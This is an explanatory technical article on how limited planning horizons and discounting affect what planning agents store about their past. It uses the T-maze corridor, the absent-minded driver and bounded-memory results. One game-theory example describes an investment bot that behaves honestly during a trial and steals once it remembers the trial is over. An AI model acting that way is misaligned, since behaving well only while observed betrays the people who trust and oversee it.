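# Do planning agents with limited look-ahead keep information about their past?

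## What do look-ahead, memory and retention mean?

A planning agent is a system, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Any real planning agent predicts only so far into the future and stores only part of what it has observed. These limits interact because a stored fact becomes useful at some later moment, and an agent whose predictions stop short of that moment may find no benefit in storing it. Decision theory, information theory and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) are all relevant to whether short-sighted agents therefore lose track of their past.

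### The corridor task

A small task called the T-maze illustrates most of the problem. An agent stands at the start of a corridor and sees a cue, left or right, each with probability one half. It then walks L steps past walls that look the same throughout. At the junction at the far end, it gets a reward of 1 for turning the way the cue indicated and 0 for turning the other way. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used the task to test a neural network with built-in memory on corridors of 5 to 70 steps. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins corridors end to end with a fresh cue at the start of each, so the agent has to overwrite the old cue as well as keep the new one.

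The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the corridor, it is the agent's position and which side has the reward. An action is one of the agent's options (step forward, turn left, turn right), and a reward is the number it receives after acting. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) defines the task with four possible observations: the two cues, plus "corridor" and "junction". Two walks that began with different cues therefore look identical to the agent from the second step on.

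*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards. The agent sees the current state. The next state and reward depend only on that state and the action, so knowing earlier states doesn't improve the prediction, and the agent can do as well as possible by choosing its actions from the current state alone. The corridor would be an MDP if the cue stayed on the wall all the way to the junction.

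In AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025), Onno Eberhard points out that the view at the junction doesn't show which turn is right. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent gets only clues about the state. He adds that algorithms built for MDPs, such as Q-learning, fail at this seemingly trivial task. A purely reactive agent collects the reward half the time.

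The standard alternative is for the agent to keep a belief state, which is the set of probabilities it should assign to the possible current states, given its history. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would tell the agent more about its current state or raise its expected reward. Before the cue, the belief about the paying side is (½, ½). The cue changes it to (1, 0) or (0, 1). By Bayes' rule, the belief then stays the same however long the walk is, because every later view of the corridor is equally likely in both cases.

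The belief state is a standard that an agent may not meet. The agent's memory state, M = f(history), is the information it actually holds, where f can be anything from "keep everything" to "keep the last observation". An agent that has forgotten the cue has M = "corridor", and the best odds anyone could compute from that are again ½ and ½.

The task determines how far back an agent must remember. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a "correlation horizon", the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it. The delay counts as 1 when the decision depends on the current observation. A task is an MDP exactly when every delay is 1. The corridor has a correlation horizon of L + 1.

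### Four things called a horizon

That quantity extends into the past, whereas a planning horizon extends into the future. The textbook section *Planning Horizon*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines it as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do. For example, a dog that turns round when called is acting for a reward seconds away, but plausibly not for one months away. In technical work the word "horizon" covers four quantities, and confusing them can lead to errors in an argument about memory.

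Look-ahead depth, d, is the number of future steps that a planner examines. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes the usual loop in robotics: the controller searches for the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action, and searches again from the new position. A planner that works this way is called a receding-horizon planner, and one with d = 1 is called myopic. The planner ignores any reward that comes after step d. At the start of a ten-step corridor, a planner with d = 5 therefore computes a total reward of 0 for every plan it can form, with or without the cue, so this calculation gives it no reason to store the cue.

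A discount factor γ multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less, whereas a look-ahead limit cuts off the future at a fixed depth. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, a number commonly called the "effective horizon". Bakker's agents had γ = 0.98, so their effective horizon was 50 steps.

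Other conventions give different figures for the same agent. The half-life formula in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives about 34 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps that cover all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight, which is 149 steps for ε = 5%. Rewards beyond any of these limits still count. Bakker gave a reward of 4 for a correct turn, and at the start of a 70-step corridor, that reward is still worth about 0.97 after discounting, even though the turn is well beyond the "horizon" of 50.

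One agent can have both limits at once. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) fixed an agent's search at ten steps and varied only γ. At 0.4 and below, the agent followed the myopic policy, for a total reward of 792, and at 0.6 and above it earned the optimal 33,000. Discounting can also remove the motive to gather information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a reward-only planner with one that also values information for its own sake. On a bandit task, the two behaved identically at γ = 0.9, each making about two observations. At 0.99, the planner that valued information had a success rate 22 percentage points higher.

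Episode length is how long a run lasts, whatever the agent's objective or computational limits. In the corridor, it is L + 1 actions for an agent that takes no unnecessary actions.

A training process also has a span over which it assigns credit, meaning that it can link an action to a later reward and strengthen that action. A very short span is enough to reinforce turning correctly at the junction, because the reward is immediate, but the reward for storing the cue comes L steps later. The finished agent's behaviour need not match the training span. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) equates myopic training with γ = 0 and observes that the agents it produces can still have policies that work over longer stretches.

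These quantities can differ because different things determine them. Computing power limits d, the objective contains γ, the task sets the length of an episode, and the learning algorithm determines the reach of credit. They can differ widely, as in DreamerV3, an agent trained to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). DreamerV3 learns from futures that it imagines with a learned model of its world, but it doesn't imagine any futures when it acts.

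| | Bakker's recurrent network | DreamerV3 in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead when acting | none | none |
| Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | 50 steps | about 333 steps |
| Episode length | 71 actions or more in the longest corridor | up to 36,000 steps |
| Reach of credit in training | no fixed limit, since error signals pass back through the memory cells | 16 imagined steps, plus a learned estimate of what lies beyond |

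The estimate in the last cell matters a good deal for what follows. A planner can add to its search a guess at the worth of everything past the last step it examines. It then picks the actions that maximise

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_{d−1} + γᵈV(s_d) ],

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now, s_d is the state in which the search stops and V is the end-of-search value estimate. With V = 0 this is the hard cut-off again. With a perfect V, one step is enough: Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy in an MDP just takes, at every state, the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. So a search that looks one step ahead can act as though it saw to the end of the corridor.

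In a POMDP, the value estimate V has to take the memory state as an input. A V computed from the current observation alone assigns "corridor" the same value whether or not the agent still has the cue, so a shallow planner that relies on it cannot value the cue any better than it could without V.

Planners commonly combine shallow search with a value estimate. The planner in *TD-MPC2* (2023), a method for controlling simulated robots, adds a learned value to the end of each short plan. According to *HaM-World* (2026), its official configuration plans three steps ahead. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies a learned value at every waypoint of the plan.

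In practice, a value estimate does not fully replace looking ahead. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DreamerV3 agents trained on 50 imagined steps scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for agents trained on 10, even though both had a value estimate for the steps beyond. But looking further ahead does not always help. When *HaM-World* extended its planner from 6 steps to 20, returns fell on three of four tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%.

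### Retention in bits

"The agent remembers the cue" is too loose a statement to measure. Retention is the statistical dependence between what exists now and some past state, and its measure is mutual information. For a past fact X and a present memory state M,

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing M, and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty after seeing it, both in bits. A cue that is equally likely to be left or right has H(X) = 1 bit. If M is a perfect copy of the cue, H(X | M) = 0 and retention is 1 bit.

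Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so retention is about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003) obtains this figure for a disk drive that flips a tenth of its bits. He treats the disk as a communication channel from one time to another in the same place, and a memory is the same kind of channel. If each step of the walk carries a 10% risk of a flip, the cue's retention falls to about 0.08 bits after five steps and 0.008 bits after ten.

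The number of bits retained doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. An agent that follows the 0.53-bit copy turns correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so about half the information gives it four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. A copy that is always wrong retains the full bit, because an agent that knows this can turn the other way.

An agent may also have to retain information that its current action doesn't depend on. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the least memory that lets an agent reproduce an expert's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a robot learns early which way to grasp an object and where to put it, and then waits. Nothing it does while waiting depends on either cue, yet it must carry 2 bits until the grasp, 1 bit until the placement and none after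 that. If the placement cue will reappear in time, the robot can drop that bit. By the same reasoning, the agent in the corridor must carry 1 bit at every step up to the junction, although it doesn't use that bit before then.

### Where the information sits, and what put it there

The cue's bit can be stored inside the agent or outside it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page and so doesn't need to remember its number. An agent in the corridor could likewise scratch an arrow on the floor. The rewarded side is part of the world's state, so the world as a whole holds the full bit throughout the walk, even when the agent holds none. A claim of outside retention should therefore specify which part of the surroundings carries the bit and whether the agent will be able to read it when it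 needs to.

Memory designs also differ in how information gets stored, and some store it automatically. A sliding window holds the last m observations, whether or not they are useful, so a window longer than the corridor keeps the cue without any decision to keep it. But AIhub explains that the number of samples an agent needs for learning generally grows exponentially with m. Eberhard and his co-workers propose a running average of past observations, in which the cue's contribution shrinks by a constant factor at each step but never reaches zero. In exact arithmetic, the average therefore retains the whole bit at any distance, and any loss in practice comes from limited resolution.

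Designers can also give an agent an unreliable memory, and the agent then adapts its behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulated agents in a T-maze where they first had to look for the cue. With a 40% chance of memory loss, the agent learned to take extra looks. At 70%, it went back to check after it seemed to have forgotten, and with no memory, it skipped the search and guessed.

The agent must choose to write other kinds of memory, and doing so may take time or reduce its reward. Bakker also tested this arrangement. One of the rival systems had a single memory bit, as much as the task requires, which its controller could switch on and off. It did worst of the three systems, while the recurrent network succeeded in all ten runs at every corridor length up to 50. Bakker suggests this was probably because the memory-bit system never computed how its performance depended on past events,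 so credit for setting the bit was poorly directed.

The recurrent network's memory is neither clearly free nor clearly chosen. Its gates learn during training which information to admit, hold and release, based on rewards at the ends of whole runs. Once trained, the network does not evaluate on each walk whether the cue is worth remembering. By contrast, a planner that chooses whether to set a memory bit can base that choice only on its own look-ahead and any value estimate it adds.

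Whether a limited horizon makes an agent forget is a different question from whether capable agents tend to preserve the past. The first can be tested by fixing the task, shortening one of the four horizons, and checking whether the bit survives to the junction. The second is about all agents that perform well, however they plan, and it covers the marks they leave on their surroundings as well as what they hold inside. A theorem about all high-scoring agents could therefore be true even if a particular five-step planner drops the cue at the first step and scores badly.

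## When does knowing the past help a planner?

An agent doesn't need memory just because it plans far ahead. In a fully observed MDP with known transition probabilities, even a planner that looks a million steps ahead gains nothing from remembering the previous step.

### Why memory is worthless in a fully observed MDP

Let Vₖ(s) be the most reward that an agent in state s can expect over its next k steps. With no steps left, V₀(s) = 0, whatever happened earlier. With k steps left, the best the agent can do is

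Vₖ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to how the agent came to be in s. So if the past makes no difference with k − 1 steps to go, it makes none with k steps to go. It makes none with zero steps to go, and therefore it never does. An agent with a complete diary and an agent with no diary can expect exactly the same reward.

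The result carries over to endless tasks with discounting, because rewards more than k steps away add at most γᵏ r_max/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) states as a lemma that some fixed rule from current states to actions earns as much, from every starting state, as any policy that uses the whole history. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that an agent with several objectives doesn't need the history either. Policies that use only the current state can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where an objective can improve only at another's expense.

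An agent with a fixed deadline needs to keep track of time, since the best action may depend on how many steps remain. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) handles this by making the time part of the state.

### Four ways the past can matter

The argument assumes that the agent sees s and knows P, that r depends only on the present, and that nobody in the world reacts to facts outside s. Knowing the past can help when any of these assumptions fails.

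The corridor is a case of hidden state. How much an agent loses by forgetting depends on the task, and the ratio of its earnings with memory to its earnings without has no upper limit. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes a player who sees one of n equally likely options and must then name it twice, the second time from memory. A player who remembers always earns 1, but one who forgets names it correctly the first time, guesses the second time, and earns 1/n on average.

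Memory also helps an agent that is still learning how its world works. Suppose it faces two levers with unknown odds of a payout. The visible state is the same at every pull, but the agent should use its record of past wins to choose the next lever. The odds act as a hidden state that never changes. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, cite earlier results on agents that try to identify a fixed, unknown state from noisy signals. These results show that an agent with finite memory can't do as well as one that remembers everything, and that each increase in memory raises the best payoff it can achieve.

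Some goals depend on the past, such as finishing what one began, keeping a promise, or visiting each place once. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sees only its coordinates and must visit two zones without ever touching lava. Its coordinates don't show whether it touched lava earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must collect metal and take it to a marketplace, where it earns a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The paper builds on the "reward machine", a small automaton that changes state at relevant events and holds just enough history to determine the reward. If the agent can see both the automaton's state and the world's state, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process.

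The same trick works for many other goals. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) discusses an office robot that mustn't let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. Adding the mail's waiting time to the state makes the reward depend only on the current state, but increases the number of states. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers a planner whose objective depends on both the average and the variance of its total reward, and includes the reward collected so far in the planner's state.

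Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a test for when an agent may treat two histories as the same, and so doesn't need to remember which one occurred. The histories must end in the same physical state, the agent must be indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions must still hold when the same further step is added to each. An agent that has to visit each of n rooms once therefore needs to remember which rooms it has visited, but not the order. This takes at most n − 1 bits, because the agent can see which room it is in now and doesn't need a bit for that room.

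Finally, other agents may respond to what the planner did before. For example, a shopkeeper may refuse credit to customers who once failed to pay. Customers usually can't read the shopkeeper's ledger, so they have to rely on their own record to predict the response. If they could read the ledger, the present state would be enough to predict it.

Other people's memories and unknown odds are therefore forms of hidden state. Goals about history are a separate case, since an agent could see every physical detail of the present and still not know whether it had kept its promise, unless the events had left some trace. Fox treats writing to any memory as an action and reading it as an observation, so that an agent with memory can be described as a memoryless agent in a larger world.

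### What a stored item is worth

Suppose an agent already has memory state M and could also hold an item m. Over a horizon of h steps, the value of memory is

VoM(m) = max over π in Π(M, m) of E[ Σ γᵏ rₖ ] − max over π in Π(M) of E[ Σ γᵏ rₖ ],

where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1. Π(M) is the set of policies that can use M and the current observation, and Π(M, m) is the set that can use m as well. In the corridor without discounting, the best return is 1 with the cue and ½ without it, so the cue is worth ½, provided that h reaches the junction.

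Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the ratio of the two returns instead of the difference. The difference is more convenient here because one can compare it directly with the cost of storage.

In the formula, the value of memory should include only the gain from information that the agent once had. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, point out that the standard description of a game does not separate the information a player receives under the rules from what the player remembers. In one game that Berker and colleagues analyse, the best plan earns 2/3 without recall, 3/2 if the player remembers everything it once knew, and 2 if it also learns the result of a chance event that it never observed. Memory is therefore worth 5/6 in this game, and the remaining 1/2 is the value of new information.

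For a single planner, the value of memory can't be negative. Every policy in Π(M) is also in Π(M, m), because an agent that holds m can ignore it, so the best policy in Π(M, m) is at least as good as the best in Π(M). The statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing experiments uses the same idea, that someone with richer data can imitate someone with poorer data.

The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good gave a more detailed version in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step. Let f(j, k) be the probability that a record reads k, multiplied by the expected payoff of action j when it does. An agent that consults the record can choose the best action for each reading, while an agent that doesn't must choose one action for all of them. Good's inequality is

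Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The inequality holds because, for each reading k, the best action for that reading does at least as well as any action fixed in advance. In the corridor, f is ½ when the turn matches the cue and 0 otherwise, so the left side is ½ + ½ = 1 and the right side is ½. The two sides are equal when one action is best for every reading, and then even an accurate record doesn't help the agent.

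Good applied his result about evidence in general to stored evidence too, reasoning that consulting a record is itself an observation. Torsell traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its assumptions. For example, looking must use up nothing of value, and it must not change how well the available actions turn out.

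The proof also compares the *best* plans with and without the item, and a planner may not find the best plan. Berker and colleagues construct a one-player game in which, without recall, only one plan is stable, meaning that no change at a single decision point would improve it. That plan earns 1. Giving the player perfect recall creates a second stable plan that earns almost nothing, and a player who reconsiders one decision at a time can get stuck with it.

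Storage has the same difficulty, because keeping a fact helps only if a later step uses it. Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, observe that remembering something is less rewarding if the agent will discard it later, and that this gives their optimisation problem many local minima. In the corridor, an agent that neither stores the cue nor consults its memory at the junction gains nothing by starting to do only one of them.

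### The absent-minded driver

A puzzle shows how much a planner can gain from a single bit of information about the past. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second to his home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

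Any plan must therefore treat both intersections alike. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest when 4 − 6p = 0, or p = 2/3, and the payoff is then 4/3. (Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25.)

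Now suppose he can remember one bit, which records whether he has passed an intersection. He continues at the first, exits at the second, and earns 4. The bit adds 4 − 4/3 = 8/3 to what he can earn, which is twice what he can earn without it.

This problem has no chance events, and the driver knows everything about the map except where he is on it. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness: he can't tell apart two moments on the same journey. Berker and colleagues prove that in a one-player game with neither chance events nor absentmindedness, recall doesn't improve the payoff, because the player can fix the whole sequence of moves in advance. They also bound how much absentmindedness can reduce the payoff in games without chance events. For the driver, their formula gives an upper bound of 4 on the factor by which perfect recall can multiply his payoff, and the actual factor is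 3. The loss can be much larger in longer tasks. In another of their examples, a player whose memory resets every round must play left n/2 times and then right n/2 times. The player would always succeed with recall, but the best chance of success without it is 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for n = 10.

The puzzle is famous for an apparent inconsistency in the driver's planning. Suppose he adopts p = 2/3 and later finds himself at an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips, so it seems natural for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. With that belief, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the best plan from here on gives p = 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same, yet he wants to change his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations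 at the planning and action stages differ but are not inconsistent. This disagreement doesn't affect the figure of 8/3, which comes from comparing plans made in the bar. It also doesn't arise if the driver has the bit, because he then always knows which intersection he is at.

### Costs, limits and stale records

The driver should be willing to give up as much as 8/3 of his payoff for a pebble to move from one pocket to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately exclude such memory aids, so they leave out the trade-off between having more memory and giving up payoff to get it. When storage reduces the payoff, an agent should store an item only if the item adds more than storing it takes away. If holding the cue reduces the payoff by 0.01 per step, for example, an agent in the undiscounted corridor should store it only when the corridor is shorter than 50 steps. Fox and Tishby model the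 burden of memory as a limit on the rate at which information can pass from one memory state to the next, so the agent keeps only information useful enough to justify the capacity it takes up.

Two common ways to limit an agent's memory are *bounded recall* and *bounded memory*. Under bounded recall, the agent has only a sliding window over the last m events. Under bounded memory, it has a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them, and each state can summarise events from any time. The agent that must avoid lava needs only one bit of bounded memory to record whether it has ever touched any, whereas a window of any fixed length can be too short. A short window is sometimes enough, though. Fox mentions agents that played Atari games successfully using only the four most recent screen frames (bounded recall with m = 4).

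Monte and Said study bounded memory in a changing world. Their example is a firm that must decide each period whether to make a product, without seeing whether demand is high or low. Demand switches with probability α each period, and each period's result correctly indicates demand with probability q. The firm maximizes its average payoff over an endless run of periods, so the results don't depend on a short horizon.

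Suppose each signal is right with probability q, and demand switches between signals with probability α. If α ≥ q(1 − q), a firm with one bit of memory does as well by acting on the latest signal as one that keeps every record and reasons perfectly. For signals that are right 90% of the time, the threshold is a 9% chance of switching. Because demand may have switched since the last signal, even a perfect reasoner can only become so confident. At or above the threshold, its confidence in either state before a new signal settles at no more than q. A contrary signal then lowers that confidence to one half or less, so earlier records can't outweigh the latest signal.

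Extra memory can be useless even when a perfect reasoner would benefit from older records. Suppose the firm has three memory states, "high", "unsure" and "low". Monte and Said consider rules that treat high and low signals symmetrically and never move against a signal. With 90% accurate signals and a switching probability between about 7.6% and 9%, the firm never enters the "unsure" state under the best such rule. Passing through it would delay the firm's response to a real change in demand, and the harm from that delay outweighs the benefit of caution.

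An extra memory state can have negative value if the firm has to use every state it has. Economists would say that such a firm lacks "free disposal", the ability to discard something without loss. At a switching probability of 8%, any three-state rule that uses all its states does worse than the two-state rule, although a four-state rule does better than both. The differences are small. By Monte and Said's formulas, stepping through three states in order lowers the average payoff by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the loss approaches zero if the firm enters the middle state rarely enough. This is consistent with the proof that memory can't have negative value, because that proof assumes the agent can ignore what it stores.

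### When others know that an agent remembers

The proof also assumes a single planner. When there are other players, a better memory can leave everyone worse off, even if the player who has it is free to ignore it. Berker and colleagues give an example in which Alice, who has a little money, starts with a free trial of an investment bot called Bobble. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the relationship ends and Alice gets a small compensation. Otherwise, she can hand over her money, which Bobble can either multiply for both of them or steal.

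If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, any attempt to steal might happen during the trial and end the game, so its best policy is to cooperate every time. Alice can work this out, so she trusts Bobble and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice can work this out too, so she leaves at the start. Both players' payoffs can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would get if Bobble couldn't remember.

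Bobble could still choose to ignore its memory, but it cannot commit to doing so, and Alice responds to what she expects it to do. If Bobble gained the memory without her knowing, she would go on trusting it, and Bobble would benefit from remembering while Alice ended up worse off.

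## How does the depth of look-ahead change what a planner chooses to store?

The value of a memory depends on how far ahead a planner counts its returns, so two planners in the same corridor can value the same cue differently. When storage carries a penalty, that difference determines which planner still has the cue at the junction.

### The storage rule

Suppose that holding the cue reduces the reward by c at each of the L steps to the junction, and that having it there raises the expected reward from ½ to 1. An agent that weights every step equally gains ½ − cL by keeping the cue, so it should keep it if ½ exceeds cL.

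A planner with a hard cut-off at depth d follows this rule only if L is at most d. If L exceeds d, the junction lies outside the search. Storing the cue then appears to cost c at every visible step and to earn nothing, so the planner drops it, however small c is. (This counts a junction d steps away as visible. If the turn itself uses up one of the d steps, the junction has to be one step closer, and nothing else changes.)

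A discounting planner takes the junction into account at any distance but gives it less weight. At the start of the corridor, the gain is worth γᴸ/2. The payments add up to c(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹), which equals c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ). The planner therefore keeps the cue if

γᴸ/2 > c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

With L = 10 and c = 0.01, the gain from keeping the cue equals the total penalty for storing it at about γ = 0.78. At γ = 0.7, the gain is 0.014 and the penalty is 0.032, so the planner drops the cue. It keeps the cue at γ = 0.9, where the gain is 0.174 and the penalty is 0.065.

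A discount factor of 0.78 gives an effective horizon of about 4.5 steps, less than half the length of the corridor. A planner with γ = 0.8, whose effective horizon is five steps, therefore stores the cue, while a planner that searches exactly five steps ahead doesn't. The table shows the highest penalty per step at which each planner still calculates that keeping the cue is worthwhile.

| Corridor length | Cut-off at d = 5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 | No limit |
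|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.1 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.05 |
| 20 steps | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| 50 steps | 0 | 0.0000014 | 0.0021 | 0.01 |

Li (2025), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, derives almost the same rule for any record that the agent is certain to need once, at a known time. (Li starts the clock one step later, so the gain has an exponent of L − 1.) Li points out that being certain to need a record isn't enough to justify storing it, because any upkeep penalty makes the record a net loss if the wait is long enough, even for an agent that doesn't discount.

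Memory can also vary in accuracy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) models a consumer who chooses how accurately to remember past information about income. Greater accuracy reduces the noise in the consumer's memory but also reduces utility. In the corridor, a cut-off planner that could set its memory's accuracy would choose the lowest level whenever the junction was beyond its look-ahead.

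### When storage is free

At c = 0, a planner whose search stops short of the junction assigns the same value to keeping the cue as to dropping it, so whether the cue is kept depends on the default its designer chose. If the memory holds everything until something deletes it, the cue is still there at the junction. If each new observation overwrites the last unless the planner prevents it, the cue is gone after one step. Finding the cue in such a planner's memory at the end of an experiment therefore doesn't show that the planner assigned any value to keeping it.

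Any planner with γ above 0 strictly prefers to keep a free cue, because γᴸ/2 is always positive. But the preference can be so weak that a small error in the planner's estimates could outweigh it. In a ten-step corridor, γᴸ/2 is about 0.0005 at γ = 0.5 and 0.00000000005 at γ = 0.1.

When a limited memory is full, keeping the cue means dropping something else and losing whatever that item would have earned. *MemPrice* (Zong, Piao and colleagues, 2026) turns this loss into an explicit price for language agents, which can hold only a limited amount of text in view. The price rises when the agent has been using more than a target share of its space and falls when it has been using less. The agent keeps an item in full detail only if the item's estimated benefit exceeds the price of the space. Because the price is based on past use of space, the method needs no forecast of how long the interaction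 will last, but it does need an estimate of each item's usefulness.

### Regret at the junction

A receding-horizon planner plans again after every step, so it can usually correct short-sighted choices as new events come within its horizon. But it can't recover a discarded memory by planning again.

In the ten-step corridor with c = 0.01, a planner with d = 5 drops the cue immediately because its look-ahead covers five steps of cost and no reward. Five steps later, the junction comes within its look-ahead. Holding the cue from here would earn 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 more than guessing, but the planner no longer has it. It guesses and earns 0.5 on average. It would have earned 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it had kept the cue from the start.

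Recovering a lost memory can take more look-ahead than keeping it would have. Even if the cue were still on the wall at the entrance, this planner wouldn't go back to look at it, because the trip takes five steps back and ten forward. The reward would be 15 steps away, again farther than it can search.

A discounting planner that drops the cue doesn't later reverse its ranking of the two plans, as the cut-off planner does. With γ = 0.7, having the cue halfway along the corridor would have a net value of 0.056, but the planner's first calculation already included this benefit. Discounted back to the start, the benefit is 0.009, which is less than the 0.028 penalty for carrying the cue over the first five steps, so the planner would make the same decision again. The cut-off planner reverses its ranking because its first calculation left out the junction.

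### Adding an estimate of what lies beyond

An end-of-search value estimate can correct the decision without a deeper search. With d = 5, the search ends halfway along the corridor. The true value at that point is 0.95 with the cue (a reward of 1 minus 0.05 for keeping the cue the rest of the way) and 0.5 without it. A planner that uses these values computes −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.9 for keeping the cue and 0.5 for dropping it, so it keeps the cue.

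The estimate has to depend on the memory state, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. The planner keeps the cue if its estimates for the two situations differ by more than 0.05, the penalty for carrying the cue that far. The true difference is 0.45, so each estimate could be wrong by almost 0.2 without changing the decision.

Research on control offers more general results about how search depth and value estimates interact. For one class of control problems, *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (Kunisch and Pfeiffer, 2018) proves that when a receding-horizon planner has only an approximate value function at the end of its search, the error in its actions falls exponentially as the search gets longer. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a performance bound for a planner that searches H steps ahead with a learned value estimate. Searching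 H steps instead of one shrinks the effect of errors in the value estimate by a factor of at least γᴴ⁻¹, but adds the effect of errors in the planner's world model. A longer search is therefore worthwhile when the value estimate is weaker than the model.

In experiments, *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that planners with a value estimate outperformed planners of the same depth without one, and that searching five steps ahead with the estimate did about as well as searching 20. The paper suggests that model errors build up over the longer search. None of these three works examines what the planner should remember, so they support the general mechanism but not a specific claim about memory.

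For memory, the hard part is learning the estimate. A planner that has always dropped the cue has never reached the junction with it, so its own experience contains no evidence that the cue is worth 0.45 at the halfway point. That evidence has to come from runs in which the agent happened to carry the cue and then used it, or the estimate could come from a separate computation. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* takes the second approach in robotics, using the approximate value function that some planning algorithms already compute while finding a solution. Letting training, rather than the planner, determine what the memory stores also avoids the difficulty.

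### When short-sightedness does no harm

In the corridor, the planner knows exactly when it will need the cue. Li also considers a record that the agent may need at any stage, or never. Let hₜ be the chance that the need arises at stage t, given that it hasn't arisen earlier. Let g be the gain from having the record at that moment and c the upkeep per stage. The value of still having the record at stage t is

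Rₜ = max{ 0, −c + hₜg + (1 − hₜ)γRₜ₊₁ },

and R is 0 after the last stage. The 0 inside the brackets is the option of dropping the record.

Li's example has three stages and no discounting. The record is certain to be needed at the third stage, where using it brings a gain of 2, and its upkeep is 1/5 per stage. Keeping the record is therefore worth 2 − 3/5 = 7/5. A myopic planner compares the expected gain at the current stage with the upkeep. At the first stage, the expected gain is 0 and the upkeep is 1/5, so the planner erases the record and gains nothing.

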